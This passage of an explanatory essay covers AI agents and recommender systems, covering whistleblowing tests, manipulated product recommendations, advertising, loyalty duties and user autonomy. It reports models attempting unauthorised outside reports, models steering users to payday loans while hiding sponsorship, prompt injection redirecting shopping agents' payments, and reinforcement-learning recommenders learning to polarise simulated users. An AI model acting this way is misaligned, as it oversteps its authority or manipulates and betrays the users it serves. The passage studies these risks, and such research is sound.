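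The scenarios were fictional, and the instructions encouraged independent action, so the tests do not show that Claude would report an ordinary user. Later that year, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another in invented situations, and tried it on 14 models from several companies. Some models attempted to report an organisation even when the supposed misconduct was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. This suggests they were responding partly to story elements like secret documents and complicit managers, and not only to the harm.

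A disclosure can be right in principle even if the user did not want it. Under contextual integrity, the user's wishes are important but do not override every other norm. Many countries require certain professionals to report suspected child abuse or money laundering, even if their clients object. If falsified trial data would lead doctors to prescribe a dangerous drug, future patients have a strong interest in someone telling the regulator, and a person in the agent's position who kept quiet would share some of the blame.

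The harder question is whether an agent can identify such cases reliably enough. Suppose agents read a million users' mailboxes, and 100 contain evidence of a serious crime. If the agents recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly suspect one innocent user in a thousand, they would correctly report 90 people and wrongly report about 1,000, so more than nine out of ten accusations would be false. A human employee who suspects a colleague can ask questions, wait for further evidence and consult a lawyer, but an agent may have only the documents in front of it, which someone could have planted.

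Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. According to the document, reporting severe misconduct to an outside party without authorisation could be justified in principle, once Claude has exhausted other options. For now, however, Anthropic wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because Claude's judgement is not good enough, mistakes would do serious harm and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Anthropic has continued to score later models for unprompted whistleblowing in automated audits, which it reports in its system cards.

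This is a sensible default, but some victims would have benefited from a report that the model did not make. An agent can reduce this harm without choosing an outside recipient by refusing to help with the wrongdoing and telling the user why. In an organisation, it can also raise the matter with someone whom its instructions name for that purpose. Where the law requires a report, the operator can decide in advance what the agent will disclose and to whom, and tell users before they connect their accounts.

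## Manipulated recommendations: outsiders, sellers and operators

A system can also choose badly because someone has steered it. Suppose Bridget asks her agent to find a new treatment couch for the practice, and it recommends one for £900. She cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether the couch suits her best, the agent misread the specifications, the manufacturer wrote its product page to appeal to language models, or the agent's operator earns a commission on the sale.

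Manipulating a recommendation means steering the selection in ways its user would reject if she saw them. The table shows how this definition applies to the couch.

| What happened | Manipulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer added the couch's true load limit to its page, which let the agent match it to her request | No, honest optimisation | She would welcome the information |
| The couch appeared in a marked advertisement beside the answer | No, open advertising | She can see that someone paid and allow for it |
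| The agent confused kilograms with pounds | No, plain error | Nobody steered the choice |
| The manufacturer invented a clinical trial | Yes | The method works only if she does not know about it |
| The operator told the agent to favour its partners and keep quiet about it | Yes | She believed the agent was choosing for her |

A manipulated recommendation may still lead Bridget to a good couch, and may do her less harm than an honest mistake that leads her to a dangerous one. But the two need different remedies, because testers can find and correct a mistake, whereas a manipulator will look for a way round the correction. The definition also leaves room for disagreement, because Bridget might tolerate a commission that keeps the service free, while a colleague would not.

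### Writing pages for AI answers

Website owners have adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results since the 1990s, a practice called search engine optimisation. Some adjustments, such as clearer headings, also help readers, but others, such as repeating a keyword dozens of times, only improve the ranking. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues extended the practice to AI answers in *GEO* (2023) and named it generative engine optimisation. They wanted to help small publishers, who lose visitors to AI answers and have little control over how the answers present their work.

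An AI answer doesn't rank its sources in a simple list, so Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer cited a page, giving more weight to earlier sentences:

visibility = sum of (words in each citing sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ words in the whole answer

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 answered questions using the top five Google results for each, one of which another model had rewritten. A page cited in the first of an answer's four equally long sentences has about twice the visibility of a page cited in the last. Adding statistics, quotations and citations could raise a page's visibility by about 40%, so a page that had supplied a fifth of the answer would then supply 28%.

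*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains survive outside the laboratory by publishing web pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six products with the same specifications and almost the same price. One product kept its original description and reviews, and the other five had theirs rewritten by different optimisation methods. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. If the wording had no effect, each version would come first about 17% of the time. A method called CORE, which revises text in response to the rankings it receives, came first for 66% to 76% of brands.

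The method did not work on every model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same texts directly, it ranked CORE's versions last on average and most often put the original first. The three search products agreed on the best product for only about half to two thirds of brands, so a seller cannot count on one text to rank first in all of them.

Kong and colleagues also checked the rewritten descriptions for numbers that the specifications did not support. Their software flagged 86 of 400, including all 80 written by the method that adds statistics. Adding true statistics can be honest optimisation, but a seller who tells a model to add statistics may end up publishing invented ones. The check covered only numbers, so the unflagged descriptions may contain other kinds of false claims.

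The researchers gave the systems the pages' addresses, which skips the step where most real pages drop out. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) analysed almost 35,000 GPT and Gemini answers to questions that did not name a brand. When neither the brand nor its website appeared in the system's visible searches and sources, the answer mentioned the brand about 3% of the time. When the answer cited the brand's website, even without a search for the brand by name, the figure was 49% for GPT and 58% for Gemini. Tannenbaum's company works on visibility in AI search. Well-known brands may also attract both citations and mentions, so these figures do not show that a citation causes a recommendation.

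### Planted content and text that poses as instructions

Political actors can try to influence AI answers by publishing huge numbers of articles. A pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a research group. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspected they were meant for AI systems. This is manipulation under the definition, because a reader who saw a hundred copies of one claim presented as independent reports would not accept them as a hundred sources.

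The network's effect on chatbots' answers is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of responses and links to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, usually with a warning. NewsGuard had chosen claims the network was promoting and worded some questions as if they were true, so its figure reflects the worst cases more than ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the links appeared mainly where reliable sources had published little. If so, reliable coverage of neglected topics would help more than blocking one network, since another could fill the same gap.

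Other pages contain text written to look like an instruction to the assistant. A language model receives both its user's request and the pages it reads as text, so it may treat a stranger's sentence as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works if the assistant obeys the text, even when the page is unpersuasive or irrelevant.

### What shopping agents respond to

Agents that shop for people have their own weaknesses, which sellers can exploit with or without lying. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, and asked three models to choose one product for a typical person. The table shows the estimated effect of three changes on a product that an agent would otherwise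 choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models treated a sponsored tag as a small disadvantage, but sellers usually pay for a better position along with the tag. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4, while the tag multiplied them by 0.87. Together, these effects would raise a 10% chance of selection to about 25%, so the tag does little to protect users from the effect of paid position on the agent.

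All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. When Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, sales rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. The new descriptions may have been entirely honest, but the results show that an agent's choice can depend heavily on how the same product is described.

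*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, put agents on both sides of the sale. It simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants with different menus and prices. A purchase counted as a success only if it met all the customer's requirements, and a lower price made it more valuable. Several commercial models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant serving the right dishes, because they could ask about things like parking. When the search tool returned the three best matches, two models came close to the best possible result.

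Some of the businesses then claimed false awards, made up reviews, frightened customers away from competitors or tried prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but prompt injection often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send all their payments to the dishonest business.

Even agents that resisted lies did not choose carefully. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, and in some tests Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. This is an error by the agent rather than manipulation by the seller, because a restaurant that replies quickly deceives nobody. But Bridget would have good reason to object if a marketplace secretly sold the right to have an offer delivered first. Most agents also chose worse when they received longer lists of search results, which suggests that agents do not yet compare options as thoroughly as people might expect.

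These experiments used simulated shops and models from 2025. One update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the details go out of date quickly. The general sensitivity to position has lasted longer. In 2026 tests by Kong and colleagues, CORE's success rate on ChatGPT was 74% or 94%, depending only on the order in which the researchers listed the same links.

### Operators with interests of their own

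An operator has a conflict of interest when it gains from a choice that is worse for the user. It can write a preference for that choice into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on 12 models, including two from the original study.

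In one test, models recommended flights for a travel site that had sponsorship agreements with some airlines. They could choose a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. In another test, the user asked to book the cheaper flight. When the open models brought up the sponsored one anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in 72% of cases.

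The worst results came when the operator wanted to steer users in financial difficulty towards payday lenders. The open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that contained certain keywords, so a few may have warned against the loans.

Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the expensive flight fell to 1% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. Seeing the two prices side by side seems to have been enough. The defence helps only people who know to ask for a table, and only when the table includes the better alternative. It would not help someone whom an assistant had persuaded that they needed a payday loan.

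Operators can also favour their own services. Amazon's shopping agent can buy from other websites without the customer leaving the Amazon app. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. They describe an incentive to steer customers but give no evidence that Amazon does so.

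An operator's instructions can cover sources as well as products. In February 2025 users discovered that the system prompt of xAI's Grok included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that a new employee had made the change without approval and that the company had reversed it when users pointed it out. Nobody outside xAI has verified this account. Even if it is correct, users who wanted an unfiltered search would still have reason to object.

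Users could discover the instruction because xAI had not tried to hide its system prompt, as Babuschkin noted. After another unauthorised change that May, the company began publishing Grok's prompts. Publishing prompts makes this kind of interference easier to catch, but it would not reveal whether an operator favours some sources through training or its search index.

### Advertising in AI assistants in late 2026

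Advertising in AI assistants is now an ordinary business. Google brought ads to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises what the companies say about their ads:

- **ChatGPT** may show labelled ads below its responses to users of the Free and Go plans. OpenAI states that the ads do not influence the answers.
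- **Microsoft's Copilot** also places ads below the response. It uses the whole conversation to select them and introduces them with a sentence explaining the connection.
- **Google's AI Overviews** can have ads above them, below them and, in some markets, inside them.

By these accounts, the assistants do not let advertisers buy sentences in their answers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside audit that confirmed that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate from the text. Outsiders can easily see this separation, but OpenAI's claim that the ads do not influence the answers is much harder to check, because an auditor would need to compare answers to the same questions with and without an advertiser's money at stake.

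Advertising can also enter an answer through the tools an agent uses. Pouryousef and colleagues examined more than 100,000 publicly accessible servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They found evidence of advertising in only 0.57% of them. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, 9.3% were explicitly labeled, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. The ads often changed when a question suggested that the user wanted to buy something, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

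Even when an ad is properly labelled, the agent's model may leave out the label when it writes to the user. Tool developers also have a reason not to label their ads, since shopping agents tend to penalise sponsored products. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the label, the advertiser, the reason for selection and the destination to each ad as separate data fields, which the app could show to the user whatever the model wrote. This would work against careless developers, but dishonest ones could still leave the fields empty.

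*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes publishers who want agents to pass on their ads, assistant companies that earn nothing from doing so, and users who would prefer no ads at all. Sharing ad revenue with the assistant companies would give them a reason to carry the ads, but also a financial interest in which publishers their agents choose.

### Whether manipulation changes people's decisions

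*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a biased assistant can change what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick an e-book to keep, after secretly choosing a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed these books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

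| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

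Position alone had little effect, but a chatbot that argued for the sponsored books nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. The labels did not significantly reduce its influence. The chatbot that hid its intentions was less persuasive but harder to detect. Distinguishing open advertising from manipulation therefore helps in judging what an operator does, but it does not predict how strongly people will respond.

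Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those in the persuasion groups were no more likely to do so than the others. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, from roughly a third, so most people who had wanted the book still wanted it. Some of them may still have disliked the method, and how people feel about a free e-book is a poor guide to how they would feel about a larger decision such as a mortgage.

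The best-known experiments on the order of search results concern elections. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters a mock search engine to research candidates. Some saw results favouring one candidate at the top, others saw results favouring another, and a control group saw a mixture. The five experiments had 4,556 participants, including 2,150 Indian voters during the 2014 election campaign. Epstein and Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, often without their noticing.

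That percentage makes the effect sound larger than it is, because it measures growth relative to the favoured candidate's initial support. If 50 of 100 undecided voters prefer a candidate before the search and 60 do afterwards, support has grown by 20%, but only 10 more people prefer the candidate. Also, many participants were Americans judging Australian politicians they knew little about, so one search session could supply most of what they knew.

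*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), by Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that support shifted by 39%, close to the original 37%. A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22%, a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%, and only alternating the candidates' results removed it. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues showed people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of results in different orders, and the order made no difference to how far opinions moved. Their further analysis suggested that people moved towards the view most common in the pages they read. Order may therefore matter mainly when it determines which pages people open.

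None of these experiments shows that a search engine has changed an election. In 2019 Epstein told the US Senate that bias in Google's results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He estimated this from search results collected from 95 people and the effect he had measured in experiments, without observing any votes. The estimate also leaves out everything else voters saw and heard during the campaign. In 2015 Google's Amit Singhal had denied that the company had ever changed its rankings to influence opinion, but his denial does not rule out that a search engine could do so. The experiment on X's feed measured changes in opinion during ordinary use, but it does not show that anyone intended them.

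Better evidence comes from a real market. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rival services. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission reported that visits to some demoted services had suddenly fallen by as much as 85% in Britain and 92% in Germany. These figures show that an operator's ranking can redirect customers on a large scale, but they don't measure how much worse the customers' purchases were.

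### The case for a duty of loyalty

A lawyer who recommends an expert witness may not secretly take a fee from the witness. Genasci Smith and colleagues want a similar duty of loyalty for companies that build or run AI agents, especially in areas such as health and finance. The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They propose four obligations:

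1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. Use the data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

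They mainly argue that disclosure is not enough. Users can evaluate a disclosed conflict only if they have time, understand it and have alternatives, and they seldom see the options the agent rejected. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning left most of the chatbot's influence intact, which supports this argument. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of June 2026 would also prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

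One objection is that somebody has to define the user's interest. Bridget may want the cheapest couch, the most durable one or the one that arrives by Friday, and she may not know which until she sees the choices. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the related point that, in research on sponsorship, a model's choice of product is not the same as the benefit to a real person. If the law let companies decide what was good for users, companies could use loyalty as an excuse to override users.

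The first obligation largely avoids this problem. A court can establish whether a company hid a commission without deciding which couch was best, just as it can punish a lawyer for a secret fee even if the witness was excellent. The second obligation is harder to enforce because it requires a judgement about harm. Regulators could begin with clear cases, such as an agent that books a hotel from an affiliated chain without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews.

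Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* that companies also object that restrictions would limit their freedom of expression or of business. The objection is reasonable where the product is openly partisan or promotional, just as customers expect a shop assistant to recommend the shop's own brand. It is weaker when a company sells an agent as the user's representative, because the company has led users to expect loyalty. Since operators have little incentive to remove their own biases, Aryal and colleagues suggest protecting users with methods that assume the conflict of interest will remain. The comparison table is a simple defence of this kind.

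Free services are a harder case, because somebody has to pay for them. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that chooses the capability, number of ads and price of each plan. Advertising can pay for a better free service, but it can also make the help less useful by favouring products that suit the user less well. The company also has a reason to hold back the free plan, because it has to keep its paid plans attractive.

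A free service may fairly show its users separate, labelled ads, set a daily limit or provide a less capable model, because people can notice these drawbacks and decide whether the service is still worth using. Hidden bias in the answers is different because users cannot tell how much it harms them, and most of the harm would fall on those who cannot afford a paid plan. Agreeing to sponsored answers in advance would mean little if users could not recognise the sponsorship when it affected them, and in the e-book experiment most people could not, even after a warning.

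## Autonomy: whether the selection serves what people want

A selecting system can fail a person even if nobody paid for or planned its choices. If Bridget keeps replying to complaints about cyclists, her feed will show her more of them. Whether she loses autonomy depends on whether the feed serves aims she would endorse on reflection and whether she can see how it influences her. Some writers think delegating selection to machines can meet these conditions and even strengthen autonomy, while others think it gradually takes autonomy away.

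### The argument that delegation expresses autonomy

The argument has four premises:

1. People cannot look at everything that might matter to them, so they need some method of selection.
2. A person can choose a helper for her own reasons and set limits on its work.
3. The helper selects according to her aims.
4. She uses the time it saves and the material it finds for things she cares about.

If all four hold, she acts on her own aims when she delegates, just as she does when she hires an accountant.

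Hardly anyone disputes the need for selection. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* that a chronological feed, which some people hope will suffice without predictions, asks too much of users, because it leaves all the searching and prioritising to them and becomes unmanageable as they follow more accounts. They want to protect what they call attentional agency, the ability to direct one's attention deliberately and for reasons. Someone who scrolls through 300 posts to find the four she needed has kept control of her attention but gained little from that control.

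The premise that people choose their helper is easier to attack. Most users of a ranked feed never picked it, because it came with an app their friends were already using. A defender can accept this and limit the argument to cases where people had a real choice, such as a professional who compares three mail agents and installs one. The narrower argument avoids the objection but no longer covers most social media.

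Critics also argue that a feed does not follow a person's aims, because it infers them from clicks and combines them with the operator's own objective. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) replies that language model agents could act as "Attention Guardians" that learn a person's values by discussing them with her instead of inferring them from her behaviour. This reply concerns systems that people could build, so it does not defend the feeds they use now.

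AI search shortens many tasks, but a feed that predicts well can take up more time than it saves. Facebook and Instagram users spent substantially less time on the platforms when researchers removed the ranking. The extra time is not necessarily wasted, because an hour of well-chosen lectures may be exactly what someone wanted. But the operator cannot tell from viewing time how much the user valued that hour.

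### The argument that delegation erodes autonomy

The opposing argument draws on the idea of a nudge, a feature of a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. For example, a cafeteria can nudge its customers by putting the salad in front of the lasagne. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) argues that systems built on large amounts of personal data produce a more powerful nudge, which she calls a hypernudge. These systems keep rearranging each person's options in response to what that person does, send data about the person back to the designer for other uses, and adjust the options again as trends appear across the whole population.

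Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything. The hump is the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances as well as speeding cars, whereas the navigation calculates a new route whenever the driver ignores a suggestion. A hump also affects one or two vehicles at a time, but a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once.

Put as premises, the argument is:

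1. The influence is hidden.
2. It adapts to each person.
3. It shapes the wants it claims to serve.
4. People who act under this kind of influence are not acting on their own aims.

Most people know that feeds are ranked, and X publishes code, but the influence can still be hidden because users don't know what the ranking moved or left out on a given day. When Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds, most participants noticed no difference, although the change affected their feelings about the opposing party.

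Adaptation can also help people. A new route helps a driver who misses a turn, and a good librarian remembers what a reader enjoyed. But the driver chose the destination, whereas the operator of a feed sets its objective, so the system may keep adjusting until the user does what the operator wants. Adaptation threatens autonomy when the person has not chosen the goal, or would reject it if she knew what it was.

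One objection to criticizing feeds for shaping what people want is that everything does. A teacher who awakens a pupil's wish to play the cello, for example, has not wronged the pupil. A critic of feeds can answer that the pupil knows who is influencing her and can argue back, and that teachers rarely encourage wishes because they are easy to satisfy. Whether feeds favor wishes that are easy to satisfy is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from simulations.

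The final premise connects influence to autonomy. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum set out to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In a related article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They accept that this can cost people money, but consider the damage to autonomy more serious.

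*Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether autonomy was lost. For example, a smoker who has long wanted to quit might stop because an app secretly times its most frightening messages for his weakest moments. The app manipulated him, but he did what he wanted to do. Susser and colleagues could reply that he had no chance to weigh the influence and decide whether to accept it.

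Part of this disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. The app reduced his autonomy by definition if autonomy requires freedom from hidden influence, but it may have increased his autonomy if people only need to act on aims they endorse. Both sides could still agree to ask him whether he would have stopped without the app and whether he minds how it worked.

Yeung does not think that notice and consent make hypernudges legitimate. A user who accepts an app's terms approves an influence that will later change many times in response to data that do not yet exist. She can consent to being influenced in general but can hardly evaluate particular influences in advance.

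### Why behaviour can misreport what people want

Operators usually infer what people want from how those people behave. Economists call these inferred wants revealed preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

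A simplified version of their model shows how this misleads an operator. Suppose each item in a feed costs the user 0.3 in time she could have spent on something else. After each item, there is a fixed chance that she continues to another:

expected items = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of continuing)

net value = expected items × (value of an item − 0.3)

| Content | Value of an item | Chance of continuing | Expected items | Net value |
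|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful articles | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Moreish clips | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 × (−0.1) = −1 |

The operator can count the items but cannot observe their value. If it maximises engagement, it picks the clips, which get five times as many views and leave the user worse off than if she had not opened the app.

A user who could foresee this would stay away, and the full model allows for that. It divides her into a reflective self, who looks ahead, and an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self gets a value v from each item until she has had enough, and after each item there is a chance q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but the impulsive self continues past each one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. With W as the cost of an item:

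expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app. In the table, v = 1, W = 0.3 and q = 0.5, and only the moreishness varies.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

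In this example, as the content becomes more moreish, sessions grow from two items to three and then six, which looks like success to the operator. Engagement peaks at about 6.7 items, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. If the content becomes any more moreish, she quits altogether.

Longer sessions can also mean that people are better off. If p is zero and the reflective self wants six items, the same session length is worth 4.2 instead of 0.2. The operator cannot distinguish these cases by session length, even if its only aim is to make people happy. A well-meaning outsider's browser extension would make the same mistake if it reranked the feed using only clicks. Removing everything that is hard to put down would not help either, since such content is sometimes also better.

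The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured p for a real user. It also assumes that a user's reflective self is right about what is good for her. That is often reasonable, but someone who resolves to read only foreign news may underestimate how much she needs a silly video after a twelve-hour shift.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with people's own judgements. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, through each user's browser, the first ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order, without seeing which feed each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

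Users rated tweets from the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed. For political tweets, they rated the ranked feed's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that ranking made people spend more time there. The ranking therefore looks much better when judged by time spent than by what people said they wanted.

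The political tweets in the ranked selection were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and reading the selection left people feeling worse about the other side. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets they had rated highest. It contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups than the ranked feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side were less common, but attacks on the other side were about as frequent as before. Giving people what they ask for might therefore make them more comfortable but leave them with a more one-sided picture.

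This result complicates the idea that people click on impulse but would choose better on reflection. Earlier Facebook research by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion, found that ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own group. In politics, however, people may prefer their own side even after thinking about it.

The feed built from ratings had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. People might welcome polite posts by political opponents if the pool contained more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties between equally rated tweets by favoring the less hostile one. It greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more posts from their own side. That is encouraging, but somebody other than the user decided that hostility should count against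 a post.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also gave quick answers about individual tweets, not considered views of how to spend an evening. The study is good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, but weaker evidence of what they would want after reflection.

### How a system can gain by changing its users

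In the cases so far, the user's wants are fixed and the system misreads them. If recommendations can change what a user wants, a system may score better by changing her wants than by satisfying the ones she already has.

This risk is greatest with reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward over time. A short-sighted recommender picks the post the user is most likely to click now. One that optimises over months may learn to show posts that get fewer clicks today but lead to more later. Changing the user's tastes is one way to raise the total, so the system can manipulate users without having any concept of manipulation.

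Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated this with political articles. Their recommender made 30 suggestions to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The simulation also had a rule, based on research about social media, that articles from the opposing side push people further towards their own.

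If the recommender shows this user only left-wing articles, it will get an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that seeing eight right-wing articles first would annoy her enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 70% (an invented figure). The recommender would then get 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.7, or about 16 clicks. It would lose about two clicks early on and gain more than six later.

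The software found a strategy of this kind by itself. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their politics, then showed them mainly right-wing articles for the next quarter and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It showed centrists articles that matched their existing tastes, since the rule gave it no way to polarise them. The same pattern appeared with users the software was not trained on.

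Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define it by comparing the system with a hypothetical copy trained the same way in a world where recommendations had no effect on what people want later. If the real system ever makes a different recommendation from the copy, it is exploiting its influence over the user. The definition does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it applies even if every engineer involved would object to the result.

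A much simpler method got nearly as many clicks in the simulation. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. Operators might therefore lose few clicks by avoiding tampering, but the learning software still learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, look for a way to detect such shifts before an operator releases a system. They train a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose, and use it to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then value the same chosen items by the preferences users have at the time, by those they started with, and by those they would have developed with random recommendations. The last is a rough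 stand-in for how tastes change without a recommender.

| Simulated recommender | Value by preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An operator that measures only current engagement would rate the long-term recommender best, but its users had come to like things they would once have found worthless. The penalty prevented most of this shift and reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so optimizing only for the next click does not solve the problem.

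Both studies show that software can learn to exploit its influence on simulated users when the simulation allows for such influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising rule themselves, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-term system would act on its incentive. Real people have more varied interests, and many other things influence them.

Outside simulation, the evidence supports only part of the causal chain. Facebook and other platforms have used reinforcement learning, and field experiments such as the one by Stray and colleagues show that changing the ranking can shift attitudes slightly. On X, switching ranking on had effects that switching it off did not reverse, so some influence may last. But researchers in those experiments changed the ranking or assigned people to a feed, and none tested whether a system had learned to change its users because changed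 users were more profitable. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how often such harmful shifts happen in practice.

To find out whether user tampering happens in practice, an operator would have to run a short-term and a long-term recommender on similar groups of users for months. Researchers would need to measure what people want independently of their clicks, then check whether the long-term system gained engagement by changing those wants. Outsiders cannot run this test without the operator's help. User tampering is therefore a well-understood risk that nobody has shown to be happening on a real platform, but the lack of published tests is not evidence that it is absent.

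### Three people and their feeds

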